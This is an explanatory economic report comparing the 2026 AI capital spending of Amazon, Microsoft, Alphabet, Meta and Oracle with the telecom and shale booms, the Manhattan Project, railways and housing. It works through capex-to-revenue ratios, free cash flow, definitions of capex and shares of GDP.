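# Big Tech's 2026 AI spending compared with earlier investment booms

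## What did commentators compare in spring 2026, and why?

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta (Facebook and Instagram's parent) own the largest fleets of data centres, the buildings full of computers that run online services and artificial intelligence. The industry calls these companies hyperscalers, and some counts also include Oracle, a database and cloud company. The four plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 on buildings, chips and other equipment, mostly for AI. *Big Tech will spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year* (Goldman, 2026) reports that they spent about $410 billion in 2025 and just over $200 billion in 2024.

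In spring 2026, commentators compared Big Tech's AI spending with earlier undertakings because sums this large are hard to judge on their own. In The New York Times' *A.I. Spending Sets a Record, With No End in Sight* (2026), Karen Weise compared three months of the spending with the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The Economist compared the whole year's spending with the telecommunications boom of the 1990s and the shale oil boom of the 2010s, both of which ended badly for many investors.

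### What the money buys

Most of the spending is on computers. AI systems run on specialised chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), and a single Nvidia GPU can cost up to $40,000, according to Goldman. An eight-GPU server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a cluster of thousands or hundreds of thousands of GPUs can cost billions. The chips also need connecting cables and switches, and buildings that can draw as much electricity as a small city. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is a $27 billion project.

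Chips have shorter useful lives than buildings. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Alphabet's managers as saying that about 65 percent of the company's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The other 35 percent went to data centres, with expected lives of seven to 40 years. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that about three-quarters of Microsoft's spending in that quarter also went to short-lived assets, mainly processors.

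Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent out much of their computing power through their cloud divisions. Two of the biggest customers are OpenAI and Anthropic, which train AI models and have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to buying capacity from the hyperscalers. Meta builds for its own use. Bloomberg's *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026) reported that investors saw its plans as riskier for that reason, since a cloud company can rent out whatever it doesn't need.

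### Capex, profit and cash

A hypothetical bakery sells $1,000,000 of bread in a year, which is its revenue. It spends $700,000 on flour, wages and rent. If all payments are immediate, that leaves $300,000 of operating cash flow, the cash from running the business before it pays for any new assets. In the same year, the owner buys ovens for $400,000. This is capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on assets that last more than a year. The bakery's capex-to-revenue ratio is 40 percent. Its free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex, is minus $100,000, so the owner has to cover that amount from savings or raise it from a lender or a partner.

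The bakery still reports a profit because accountants spread the cost of the ovens over the years they should last. The yearly charge is called depreciation. If the ovens should last five years, depreciation is $80,000 a year, and the first year's profit, before tax and interest, is $220,000. If the owner buys nothing the next year and sales hold steady, free cash flow rises to $300,000 while profit stays at $220,000. These profits depend heavily on the five-year lifespan, which is a guess. If the ovens last only three years, the real cost was about $133,000 a year and the bakery's early profits were too high.

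Alphabet's 2026 accounts show the same gap on a larger scale. In the first quarter, the company took in $45.8 billion from its operations and spent $35.7 billion on capex, leaving free cash flow of $10.1 billion, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). In the second quarter, it earned $112 billion, the largest quarterly profit any company had ever made, but its free cash flow turned negative for the first time. Fortune (2026) found that 69 percent of the profit came from paper gains on Alphabet's stakes in Anthropic and the rocket company SpaceX, which provided no cash for construction.

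Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's capex had reached 121 percent of operating cash flow by the third quarter. Alphabet also spent cash in those months on a European Commission fine and on building up an inventory of AI chips that it sells to customers.

### The plans for 2026

All four companies reported their first-quarter results on 29 April 2026. Together they had spent $130.65 billion on capex in three months, 71 percent more than a year earlier. Amazon spent about $43 billion, Alphabet $36 billion, Microsoft $32 billion and Meta $20 billion. The New York Times reported that their combined sales for the quarter were $431 billion and their profit was $151 billion, although that profit too included large unrealised gains at Alphabet.

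Alphabet and Meta also raised their plans for the full year, Microsoft gave its first estimate for calendar 2026, and Amazon kept its figure at $200 billion. Bloomberg put the total at "as much as $725 billion" and The New York Times at roughly $700 billion, but both figures describe the same plans. Alphabet and Meta gave ranges, so the four companies' total runs from $695 billion to $725 billion. The higher number became the usual one. The Decoder's *Big tech's AI spending balloons to $725 billion this year*, citing the Financial Times, put it 77 percent above the 2025 total.

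The spending plans have since changed, and the table shows them through the year in billions of dollars. The company figures for January, July and October are from Fitzgerald, and those for April are from Bloomberg, The New York Times and Alphabet. The first total is from Bloomberg's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026).

| Company | January | April | July | October |
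|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (estimate) | 190 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Total | about 650 | 695–725 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The April total is still close to current plans, partly because later changes offset each other. Amazon and Alphabet raised their planned spending, while Microsoft cut its plan by $20 billion. Fitzgerald attributes the latest $5 billion of Microsoft's cut to late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers, which is a delay rather than a sign of weaker demand.

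A bigger budget also doesn't always mean more computing power. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in April that most of his company's increase came from higher component prices, especially for memory chips. Alphabet's April increase included money for its acquisition of Intersect, an energy and data-centre developer.

Spending sped up as the year went on. Fitzgerald counts over $210 billion for the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year before, and over $515 billion for the first nine months. The four companies would have to spend between $205 billion and $225 billion in the last quarter to meet their October plans. This estimate is rough because Fitzgerald's count includes equipment that Amazon leases, while Amazon's plan covers only cash spending. Amazon and Alphabet have said they will spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of a trillion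 dollars is likely.

Other published totals for 2026 are larger and cover different companies. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives $828 billion, including up to $88 billion from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The Economist's figure of about $800 billion includes Oracle.

### The two comparisons

In an article published on the day of the April results, Weise wrote that the quarter's $130.65 billion was more than three times the cost of the Manhattan Project, which TechRadar puts at roughly $36 billion after inflation. Weise made the comparison in half a sentence and drew no conclusion from it. Weise worried instead about the hyperscalers' reliance on two young customers. OpenAI alone accounted for more than 40 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog, the revenue that customers have contracted to pay but Microsoft has not yet earned.

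In May 2026, The Economist compared Big Tech's AI spending with earlier investment booms in an article that apparently ran in print as "Cash inferno". *AI capital expenditure*, a page on The world this wiki, summarizes the comparison. The site uses a language model to condense the magazine's coverage. According to the page, the five hyperscalers would spend around 40 percent of their revenue on capex in 2026, a larger share than the oil industry spent during the shale boom or the telecoms industry during the dotcom bubble.

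The same page includes a forecast that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would each have at least one quarter of negative free cash flow during the year, and that Alphabet would narrowly avoid one. The forecast was right about the general decline but wrong about Alphabet. In the third quarter, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet all had negative free cash flow, while Microsoft did not. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies still had a combined $62 billion in free cash flow over the twelve months to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

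Jeff Currie, a commodities forecaster at the investment firm Carlyle, had already compared AI spending to the shale boom in November 2025. Bloomberg's *AI Spending Frenzy Echos Early Go-Go Days of Shale, Currie Says* (2025) quotes his research note, which measured capex against cash flow rather than revenue. He wrote that capex across the energy industry had reached 110 to 120 percent of cash flow before a price crash wiped out $2.6 trillion of shareholders' wealth. Alphabet's 121 percent for the third quarter of 2026 is just above that range. But that figure covers one company in one quarter, and the four companies together still took in more cash over the year than they spent on building.

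### Two ways to build too much

Commentators make both comparisons because they suspect the companies are overbuilding. People use that word for two different outcomes, but here it means building so much capacity that customers' payments won't cover its cost.

If a bakery buys new ovens and the customers never come, the ovens are idle capacity. Most of the optical fibre that telecom companies had laid by 2002 was also idle.

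But the owner can also lose money when the ovens run all day. Suppose three other bakeries on the street bought ovens in the same year and the price of bread fell. The owner's new ovens cost $400,000 and now bring in $50,000 a year after running costs, or $250,000 over five years. The owner sells every loaf and still loses $150,000. The returns are poor because prices are too low to repay the investment, even though customers use the capacity. *AI Capex Arms Race* makes the same point about data centres, warning that infrastructure can be useful and still leave its first investors with heavy losses.

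The hyperscalers' main defence of their spending is that they are short of capacity. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said in April that cloud revenue would have been higher if the company had been able to meet demand, and Microsoft expected demand to exceed its data centres' capacity until at least the end of the year. Both companies have spending plans to defend, but cloud sales support their claim. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue doubled in the year to the third quarter, to $30.7 billion. This is good evidence that little capacity is idle now, but much weaker evidence about what that capacity will rent for in 2029, after several more years of building. Cloud companies can rent out capacity they don't need, but this protects them much less if they all have spare capacity at once, because they would then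 be cutting prices against each other.

Gerut quotes the analyst Luke Lango, who told clients in October that Alphabet had a "how do we pay for it" problem and not a "nobody wants it" problem. Lango may well be right, but a company with plenty of customers can still struggle to pay for its investments.

### What a precedent can show

An earlier boom can help explain a new one by showing how heavy investment led to losses. In the bakery's case, rivals built for the same customers at the same time, their capacity arrived together, and competition pushed prices too low to recover the cost of the ovens. One well-documented case is enough to prove that this can happen. To apply the same explanation to data centres, someone has to check each step by finding out whether the companies are building for the same customers, whether they can stop in time, and who lent the money. If a step is missing,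 the similarity may be irrelevant, however close the totals are.

Estimating how often investment booms end in a bust requires a list of booms chosen without regard to how they ended, and a count of the busts. That frequency is a starting estimate of a new boom's chance of ending in a bust, before considering anything specific to it. The telecom and shale booms can't supply this frequency, because commentators pick them for having gone wrong, and booms that paid investors tolerably well are less newsworthy.

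The Manhattan Project comparison helps readers picture the scale of $130 billion. It doesn't explain how investment booms fail or how often they do. It also can't help predict whether a data centre will earn back its price, because the project had no paying customers and its backers expected no return. The Economist's 40 percent is also a measure of scale, but it is more relevant to risk. In any industry, a company that puts 40 percent of its sales into new assets has less room for a disappointing year than one that puts in 10 percent. The ratio doesn't measure how much the companies' customers will pay.

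## Is 40 percent of revenue more than the telecom and shale booms spent?

As of October, the five hyperscalers planned to spend about two-fifths of this year's sales on capex, which supports The Economist's figure of 40 percent. Most estimates for telecom companies at the height of their boom are lower, as is the figure for the oil industry as a whole in the shale years. But companies that specialised in shale often spent more than 40 percent of their revenue, and some spent about 100 percent.

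### Rebuilding the ratio

The October plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta total between $720 billion and $740 billion. Oracle's financial year ends in May, so its figure for calendar 2026 is an estimate. *Hyperscaler Capital Expenditure*, an online compilation of company filings, lists a plan of $50 billion for the year to May 2026. Holloway (2026), in *Oracle Q1 Results*, puts the next year's plan at $90 billion to $95 billion. The midpoint of the two plans is about $71 billion, which brings the five companies' total to roughly $800 billion.

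The companies haven't reported full-year sales yet, but multiplying third-quarter sales by four gives a good approximation. Amazon (2026) reported $201.9 billion for the quarter and Meta (2026) reported $64.6 billion. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release gives $92.3 billion, and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives $127.6 billion. The total is $486 billion for the quarter, or $1.95 trillion a year.

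Third-quarter sales were fairly typical of 2026. The four companies sold $431 billion in the first quarter. For the fourth, Amazon expects $240 billion to $247 billion (Xinhua, *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines*, 2026), and Meta expects $73 billion to $76 billion (EconoTimes, *Meta’s $74.5 Billion Fourth-Quarter Revenue Midpoint Exceeds Analysts’ Average*, 2026). If Alphabet and Microsoft merely repeat their third-quarter sales, the four will sell about $538 billion. The first and fourth quarters would then average $485 billion, almost the same as the third. The second quarter was probably a little weaker, so estimating the year's sales from the third quarter may overstate them by a percent or two.

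On its September earnings call, Oracle forecast sales of at least $90 billion for the year to May 2027, about 34 percent more than the year before. The average of the two years' sales is $79 billion. Using that figure for Oracle, the five companies' sales total about $2.02 trillion, and $800 billion is 40 percent of that.

The table shows the calculation for each company in billions of dollars, using the midpoint where a company gives a range. The last column has the ratios from CreditSights' *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates*, as *Hyperscaler Capital Expenditure* quotes them. CreditSights is a research firm that advises bond investors.

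| Company | Capex, 2026 | Sales, 2026 | Ratio | CreditSights' ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | 808 | 27% | 25% |
| Alphabet | 200 | 510 | 39% | 46% |
| Microsoft | 170 | 369 | 46% | 47% |
| Meta | 140 | 258 | 54% | 54% |
| Oracle | about 71 | about 79 | about 90% | 86% |
| All five | about 800 | about 2,020 | 40% | |

The two sets of ratios agree except on Alphabet. CreditSights' 46 percent is consistent with dividing April's capex plan of about $185 billion by sales of about $400 billion, close to Alphabet's 2025 total. But Alphabet's third-quarter sales were 25 percent higher than a year earlier, and when sales grow that fast, using an old revenue figure can add several points to the ratio.

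Each of these ratios has at least doubled since 2022. That year, according to the compilation, Alphabet spent 11 percent of its sales on capex, Microsoft and Amazon about 12 percent, and Meta 27 percent.

### How far the answer moves

Amazon pulls the group's ratio down because it is mainly a retailer. When it sells a toaster, it counts the full price as revenue and then pays most of it to the supplier. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), brought in only $46 billion of Amazon's $202 billion in third-quarter sales. Without Amazon, the ratio for the other four hyperscalers is 48 percent. Oracle spends heavily relative to its revenue, but it is small, so leaving it out instead lowers the group's ratio only to 38 percent.

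AWS appears to spend a much larger share of its sales on capex than Amazon as a whole. Fitzgerald puts AWS's capex at $51.1 billion in the third quarter, or 111 percent of its sales.

| What goes into the ratio | Result |
|---|---|
| All five, full 2026 plans | 40% |
| Without Oracle | 38% |
| Without Amazon | 48% |
| Cash payments only | about 35% |
| AI-related capex only | about 30% |
| All five, latest quarter only | 47% |
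| Latest quarter, counting only AWS at Amazon | 60% |

The last two rows use Oracle's June-to-August quarter, when it spent $28.5 billion and had sales of $19.3 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). The quarterly ratio is higher than the annual one partly because spending has accelerated and because Amazon makes an unusually large share of its sales in the fourth quarter, during the holiday season.

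Some of the money is not for AI. Amazon's $220 billion includes robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). CreditSights estimated that about 75 percent of the hyperscalers' 2026 capex would go to AI infrastructure. If that share still holds, AI accounts for about $600 billion of the $800 billion, or 30 percent of revenue. Comparing that 30 percent with the older booms would be unfair, though, because the usual telecom ratios also include phone companies' ordinary repairs and replacements.

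Higher prices have pushed the ratio up too. Amazon raised its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion mainly because memory chips became more expensive, according to D'Innocenzio. Its ratio would be 25 percent instead of 27 at the old figure. The financial data company FactSet (2026) expects the five companies' spending on computing equipment to roughly double this year, to $380 billion, and attributes part of the rise to prices. The companies have to pay those prices, so the extra cost belongs in a measure of how heavily they are investing, even though it buys no extra computing power.

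Differences in accounting years have little effect on the group's ratio. Microsoft's year ends in June, so its fiscal 2026 ran from July 2025 to June 2026. *Same Capex, Different Denominators* (2026), a newsletter article, labels Microsoft's April plan of $190 billion as fiscal 2026, although the plan was for the calendar year. Dividing the current calendar-year plan by fiscal-year sales would raise Microsoft's ratio from 46 percent to about 50 percent and the group's by less than a point. The choice of year matters more for Oracle, because its spending has nearly doubled from one fiscal year to the next.

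### Four definitions of capex

Companies also define capex differently, mostly because of finance leases. A finance lease is a rental agreement that covers so much of an asset's useful life or value that accountants treat it as a purchase on credit.

Suppose the bakery takes an oven worth $100,000 on a ten-year finance lease and pays off $10,000 of that value each year. Microsoft's definition would add $100,000 to capex in the first year, while Meta's would add $10,000 in each of the ten years. Alphabet's would add nothing, because it includes only cash payments for property and equipment. Amazon's $220 billion is also a cash figure. The familiar total for the four companies therefore combines figures that measure different things.

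Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, avoids this problem by using the companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For each quarter, it adds the cash a company paid for property and equipment to the value of the new finance leases the company took on. The filings have standard electronic tags for most of these items, but where a tag is missing, Epoch estimates new leases from changes in the value of all leased assets, which may miss some. It also matches each of Oracle's fiscal quarters to the calendar quarter that overlaps with it most. Epoch leaves out operating leases, which are closer to ordinary rent, so its total is still lower than what the companies have committed to new capacity.

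Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* then fits a growth curve to the five companies' combined capex from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. Capex grew by 72 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 66 to 78 percent. The paper puts the total at nearly $500 billion in 2025 and projects $770 billion for 2026 if the trend continues. That would be 38 percent of the sales estimated above, so using one definition of capex for all five companies gives nearly the same share as using each company's own.

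Counting only cash lowers the ratio by about five points. FactSet expected cash capex of just over $690 billion for the five companies' 2026 financial years, or about 35 percent of their sales. Wallstreetcn's *More intense than the Internet bubble!* (2026) reports that the investment bank Morgan Stanley made similar forecasts in February, with the five spending 34 percent of sales in 2026, 39 percent in 2027 and 37 percent in 2028. With finance leases, the forecasts were 38, 44 and 45 percent.

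Most of the difference comes from Microsoft and Oracle. Morgan Stanley put Microsoft's fiscal 2026 spending at 29 percent of revenue without finance leases and 43 percent with them. For Oracle's fiscal 2027, it forecast 119 percent without the leases and 201 percent with them. Oracle's own plan comes to just over 100 percent for that year. Its managers say net cash spending won't exceed $70 billion, or 78 percent of revenue, because some customers pay in advance or bring their own chips.

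### Was the telecom ratio 20 percent or more than 30?

Morgan Stanley compared its forecasts with a peak of about 32 percent during the internet bubble. By that measure, the hyperscalers are spending a larger share of revenue even if one counts only cash. The bank also argued that finance leases belong in today's figure because telecom companies hardly used them. That argument is sound, since a company that leases a building for most of the building's life takes on much the same burden as one that borrows to buy it.

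Other published figures are much lower. *From Capital-Light to Capital-Hungry*, an essay on the hyperscalers' finances, reports that telecom carriers routinely spent 20 to 22 percent of sales on plant and equipment, and that their capex grew by an average of 28 percent a year from 1996 to 2000 while revenue grew by 10 percent. Those growth rates explain much of the gap, because an average for the period is well below the peak. At those rates, the ratio of capex to revenue rises by about 16 percent a year and ends the period 83 percent higher than it began. An average of 21 percent over the five years would then mean roughly 15 percent in 1996 and 27 percent in 2000.

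The comparison also depends on which companies are counted. Established phone companies had low ratios of spending to revenue because customers had been paying them for calls for decades. The ratios were far higher at the new carriers, which were laying cable before they had many customers.

The telecom boom comes closest to matching the hyperscalers when the whole American industry is counted. The essay puts carriers' total investment from 1996 to 2000 at more than $500 billion, or about $100 billion a year. US telecom revenue in 2000 was roughly $300 billion, so even an average year's capex was about a third of revenue in the best year, and spending in 2000 was well above average. If the $500 billion was all spent in the United States, the ratio for 2000 could easily have reached 40 percent. The hyperscalers' share of revenue is clearly higher than the telecom boom's average and Morgan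 Stanley's estimate of its peak, but on this broader count the two booms may have spent similar shares.

### Shale depends on who counts as an oil company

For shale, the answer depends on which companies are counted. ExxonMobil drilled for shale oil and gas, but it also ran refineries and sold fuel around the world. In 2013, it invested about $42 billion, or about 10 percent of its revenue of more than $400 billion. Fuel sales lowered that percentage, as retail sales do for Amazon, because they added a lot of revenue, much of which went to buy crude oil.

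EOG Resources, one of the largest shale specialists, spent roughly $8 billion in 2014, or about 45 percent of its $18 billion in revenue. Continental Resources, which drilled mainly in North Dakota, invested about as much as its entire revenue that year.

Currie's comparison of the energy industry's capex with its cash flow also suggests that shale companies spent more than 40 percent of their revenue. A company at the top of his range spends 120 percent of its cash flow, which is more than 40 percent of its revenue if it keeps more than a third of that revenue as cash. At the oil prices of 2012 to 2014, shale specialists commonly kept about half or more, because they sold oil from their own wells and didn't have to buy it first.

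The Economist's claim is true of the oil industry if the giants are included, but not of the shale producers alone. The hyperscalers as a group are more like ExxonMobil, with large older businesses alongside the new one. Oracle and AWS, whose investment roughly equals or exceeds their revenue, are closer to Continental.

### What the ratio leaves out

Some companies keep much more of their sales as profit than others. Microsoft kept about half of its third-quarter sales as operating profit, while Amazon kept 14 percent. Microsoft's capex, which 陆 reports as $45.2 billion, was about equal to its operating profit, while Amazon's was 2.8 times its operating profit. Amazon has the lowest capex-to-revenue ratio of the five, yet its free cash flow for the twelve months to September was minus $42.4 billion, while Microsoft's was still positive. Cash flow is a better guide than revenue to what a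 company can afford. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* cites Epoch's finding that capex has been growing about three times as fast as cash flow.

The four largest hyperscalers' combined sales rose by about 18 percent in the year to the third quarter, while the telecom carriers' sales grew by 10 percent a year. At 18 percent growth, capex equal to 40 percent of this year's sales would equal only 24 percent of sales three years from now. For a telecom company growing by 10 percent a year, capex equal to 32 percent of sales would also have equalled 24 percent of sales three years later. On this measure, the hyperscalers' heavier spending looks no worse than the telecoms', provided that their sales keep growing at the present rate and they don't have to spend as much again.

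That second condition is hard to meet because much of the equipment wears out or becomes outdated quickly. FactSet estimates that computing equipment will make up about 60 percent of the hyperscalers' capex in 2026, up from 43 percent in 2022. A $100 million building that lasts 20 years costs $5 million a year, while $100 million of servers that last six years cost almost $17 million a year. Telecom companies also bought short-lived electronics, but their cable and trenches could last for decades. Two companies with the same capex-to-revenue ratio can therefore have very different replacement costs.

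The ratio also compares AI spending with revenue that comes mostly from sources other than AI. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings* (2026) reports that advertising supplied $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion in quarterly sales. Three-quarters of Alphabet's revenue came from Google Services, the division that includes search and YouTube. The telecom ratio has a similar flaw, since established carriers paid for data networks with money from phone calls.

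Cloud revenue is a closer match for the spending, though much of it still comes from ordinary storage and computing. In their latest quarters, AWS brought in $46 billion, Google Cloud $30.7 billion and Oracle's cloud infrastructure business $7.4 billion. Microsoft reported a dollar figure for its cloud platform, Azure, for the first time, at $33.2 billion. If three-quarters of the five companies' capex went to AI, they spent about $179 billion on it in the same period, or 153 percent of the roughly $117 billion in combined cloud revenue. The percentage would probably be higher still for AI revenue alone, even including AI subscriptions and gains from better-targeted advertising.

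A ratio above 100 percent doesn't prove overbuilding, because any new business has to build before it can sell. The bakery's ratio is infinite in the months before it opens. But the two denominators are useful for different questions. A lender can use Meta's advertising revenue to judge whether Meta would survive a bad investment in data centres, but a shareholder who wants to know whether the data centres will pay for themselves can't learn that from advertising revenue.

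## How large is the spending beside the Manhattan Project and the whole economy?

The New York Times wrote that the $130.65 billion in capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta in the first quarter of 2026 was more than three times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. But the US economy was much smaller in the 1940s. As a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, the whole project cost about twice as much as the companies spent that quarter. The project lasted more than three years, though, so AI spending per year is a larger share of GDP.

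AI spending has already passed the telecom boom as a share of GDP but is still well below the housing boom of the 2000s. The claim that it will exceed the railway boom depends on a forecast that runs to 2032.

### What the Manhattan Project bought

The Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion through the end of 1945, which historians usually round to $2 billion. Most of the money paid for factories. An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, or plutonium, which reactors make from ordinary uranium. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists $1.19 billion for Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the Army separated uranium-235 from the common kind, and $390 million for the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs, cost only $74 million, or 4 percent of the total.

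Oak Ridge had several plants that enriched uranium in different ways. The plant that pushed uranium gas through porous barriers cost $512 million, and the one that used magnets cost $478 million. In a memoir passage reprinted in Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects* (2025), General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, recalled that the planners had considered a number of methods before choosing these two. The Army later added a third method, thermal diffusion, for another $16 million.

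### Three ways to compare the costs

Tech Brew's *Big Tech's AI spending problem* (2026) says the Times used the project's inflation-adjusted cost. The figures support this, because the quarter's capex would be almost 70 times the project's unadjusted cost in 1940s dollars.

Consumer prices have risen about eighteenfold since 1945, so $1.9 billion then is worth about $34 billion now. Rounding the original cost to $2 billion gives TechRadar's $36 billion. The Times was right, since the quarter's capex was 3.6 to 3.8 times these amounts.

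The multiple depends on the price index. Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011) argues against using consumer prices, since the project was a large capital investment and atomic bombs aren't consumer goods. It argues instead for the GDP deflator, which covers everything the economy produces. That index has risen only about fourteenfold, which would put the project at roughly $27 billion and the multiple at nearly five.

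Brookings' inflation adjustment, by contrast, makes the quarter's capex smaller relative to the Manhattan Project. It multiplies 1945 costs by 11.4 to convert them to 1996 dollars, although consumer prices rose less than ninefold over those years. This puts the project's total cost at $21.6 billion, which NTI, a nuclear security organisation, also gives. Consumer prices have slightly more than doubled since 1996, so the project would cost about $45 billion today, and the quarter's capex would be just under three times that.

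None of these indexes accounts for economic growth. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, puts 1945 GDP at about $228 billion, so the project's total cost was 0.83 percent of that year's output. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) gives figures that imply a 2026 GDP of about $33.6 trillion, and the quarter's capex of $130.65 billion is 0.39 percent of that. A project that took 0.83 percent of 2026 GDP would cost about $280 billion, slightly more than twice the quarter's capex.

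This reverses the headline, but it compares more than three years of spending on the bomb with three months of spending on data centres. The four companies' capital spending passed $280 billion by the end of June. Their full-year plans of $720 billion to $740 billion equal about 2.6 Manhattan Projects by this measure.

The Manhattan Project and Big Tech's capital spending figures cover different lengths of time, so this comparison uses yearly rates. The Army took charge of the project in the summer of 1942, and it spent $1.9 billion over about three and a half years, or $540 million a year. That was about 0.26 percent of GDP, which averaged roughly $205 billion from 1942 to 1945. Big Tech's first-quarter capital spending, multiplied by four, is 1.6 percent of today's GDP. Spending on the bomb was uneven, but even in its most expensive year it was probably no more than about half a percent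 of GDP.

| Measure | Manhattan Project | Four companies, first quarter of 2026 | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's consumer prices | $34–36 billion | $131 billion | AI, by 3.6 to 3.8 times |
| Total cost as a share of one year's GDP | 0.83% | 0.39% | The project, by 2.1 times |
| Spending per year as a share of GDP | 0.26% | 1.6% | AI, by about 6 times |

The inflation-adjusted figure shows how much a sum would buy, but the yearly share of GDP better shows how much of its output a country is devoting to something. By that measure, the AI buildout is much larger than the Manhattan Project.

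### One customer and no market price

The Manhattan Project's size is very little help in judging overbuilding, because the bomb had no market price and its only customer, the US government, wanted it before Germany had one. The plants didn't have to earn back the money spent on them.

That is why it made sense to pay for several routes at once. Suppose two methods each have a 50 percent chance of failing, and the failures are independent. Building one plant leaves a 50 percent chance of having no bomb, and building both reduces it to 25 percent. The second plant is worth buying as insurance, even if both work and it looks wasteful in hindsight.

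Both routes produced a working bomb, uranium for Hiroshima and plutonium for Nagasaki. If the government had known in advance that plutonium would work, it could have skipped most of Oak Ridge and saved more than half the money. No investor lost money when the Army shut down the thermal diffusion plant within weeks of Japan's surrender.

The hyperscalers are also building in parallel, and each may see extra data centres as insurance against falling behind the others. But duplicate data centres can lower each other's rents, whereas a second working uranium plant didn't reduce the income of the first.

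### Is it bigger than the railways?

Railways, highways and telephone networks are better comparisons for scale because building them took many years and a noticeable share of national output. The most ambitious estimate for AI comes from *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School. He projects $10.3 trillion of US investment from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year, and ranks this above the country's canal, railway, electrification, highway and telecom booms.

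The estimate starts from a single AI training campus that draws 200 megawatts and costs about $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. That includes $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. The United States now has about 57 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects companies to finish another 183 gigawatts by 2032, at a cost of around $7.5 trillion. They would spend the remaining $2.8 trillion by 2032 on sites that open later.

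His central scenario assumes that developers will never complete 227 gigawatts of the capacity they have announced, or 43 percent of the total pipeline, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* (Schneider, 2026) reports that he considers 183 gigawatts a conservative figure. That is still more than three times the capacity in place today.

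Articles about Van Nieuwerburgh's earlier work, including a summary by Columbia Business School, give 2.8 percent of GDP instead of 3.6. That number comes from a draft dated March 2026, in which he multiplied 200 gigawatts by the same $41 billion per gigawatt to get $8.2 trillion, then spread it over eight years with GDP growing by 5 percent a year. The capacity due by 2032 fell in the September version, but the estimate rose because that version also counts early spending on sites that will open after 2032. With the March draft's GDP projections, the September total of $10.3 trillion would average about 3.5 percent of GDP, so the larger total explains nearly all of the difference.

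He also revised the historical figures. The railway figure fell from 2.4 percent of GDP (1865 to 1890) to 2.24 percent (1870 to 1890). Telecoms rose from 0.8 to 1.1 percent for 1996 to 2003, and the interstate highways fell from 1.6 percent to slightly more than 1 percent. The new telecom figure fits the carriers' spending of about $100 billion a year in the late 1990s, when GDP averaged around $9 trillion. Brown (2026), in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*, quotes him as saying the AI buildout is 50 percent larger than the railways. That matches the March figure for railways, but by the September figures it is 62 percent larger.

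Changes of this size in six months suggest that the historical shares are rough. EconoTimes reports that Van Nieuwerburgh acknowledged in an October interview that they were calculated on different bases. He added that the railway figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives, carriages and wagons.

The railway figure leaves out the trains, while the AI figure includes the computers, which account for about two-thirds of a campus's cost. Without the computers, the buildings and power infrastructure come to about 1.15 percent of GDP a year, or half the railways' share. It would be better to add the trains to the railway total, which would narrow AI's lead by an unknown amount. Ahamed (2026), in *The AI spending boom terrifies me*, puts private investment in the railway boom of the 1870s, which ended in a crash, at roughly 2 to 3 percent of GDP.

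### Telecoms and housing

In *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026), Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, puts the hyperscalers' capex at 1.4 percent of US GDP in 2025 and, based on analysts' forecasts, at roughly 3 percent a year from 2027 to 2029. He compares this with telecom investment, which peaked at 1.2 percent in 2000, and housing investment, which peaked at 6.6 percent in 2005.

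Slok thinks the change in the share matters more than its level. An economy that always spends 5 percent of its output on houses is already set up to do so, but a sudden rise or fall forces workers and suppliers to adjust. The share going to data-centre capex would rise by 2.5 percentage points between 2023 and 2027. Housing's share rose by 2.2 points over about a decade, and telecoms' by only 0.4. The share for AI is also rising faster, by about 0.85 points a year from 2025 to 2027, compared with 0.5 for housing in its fastest three years.

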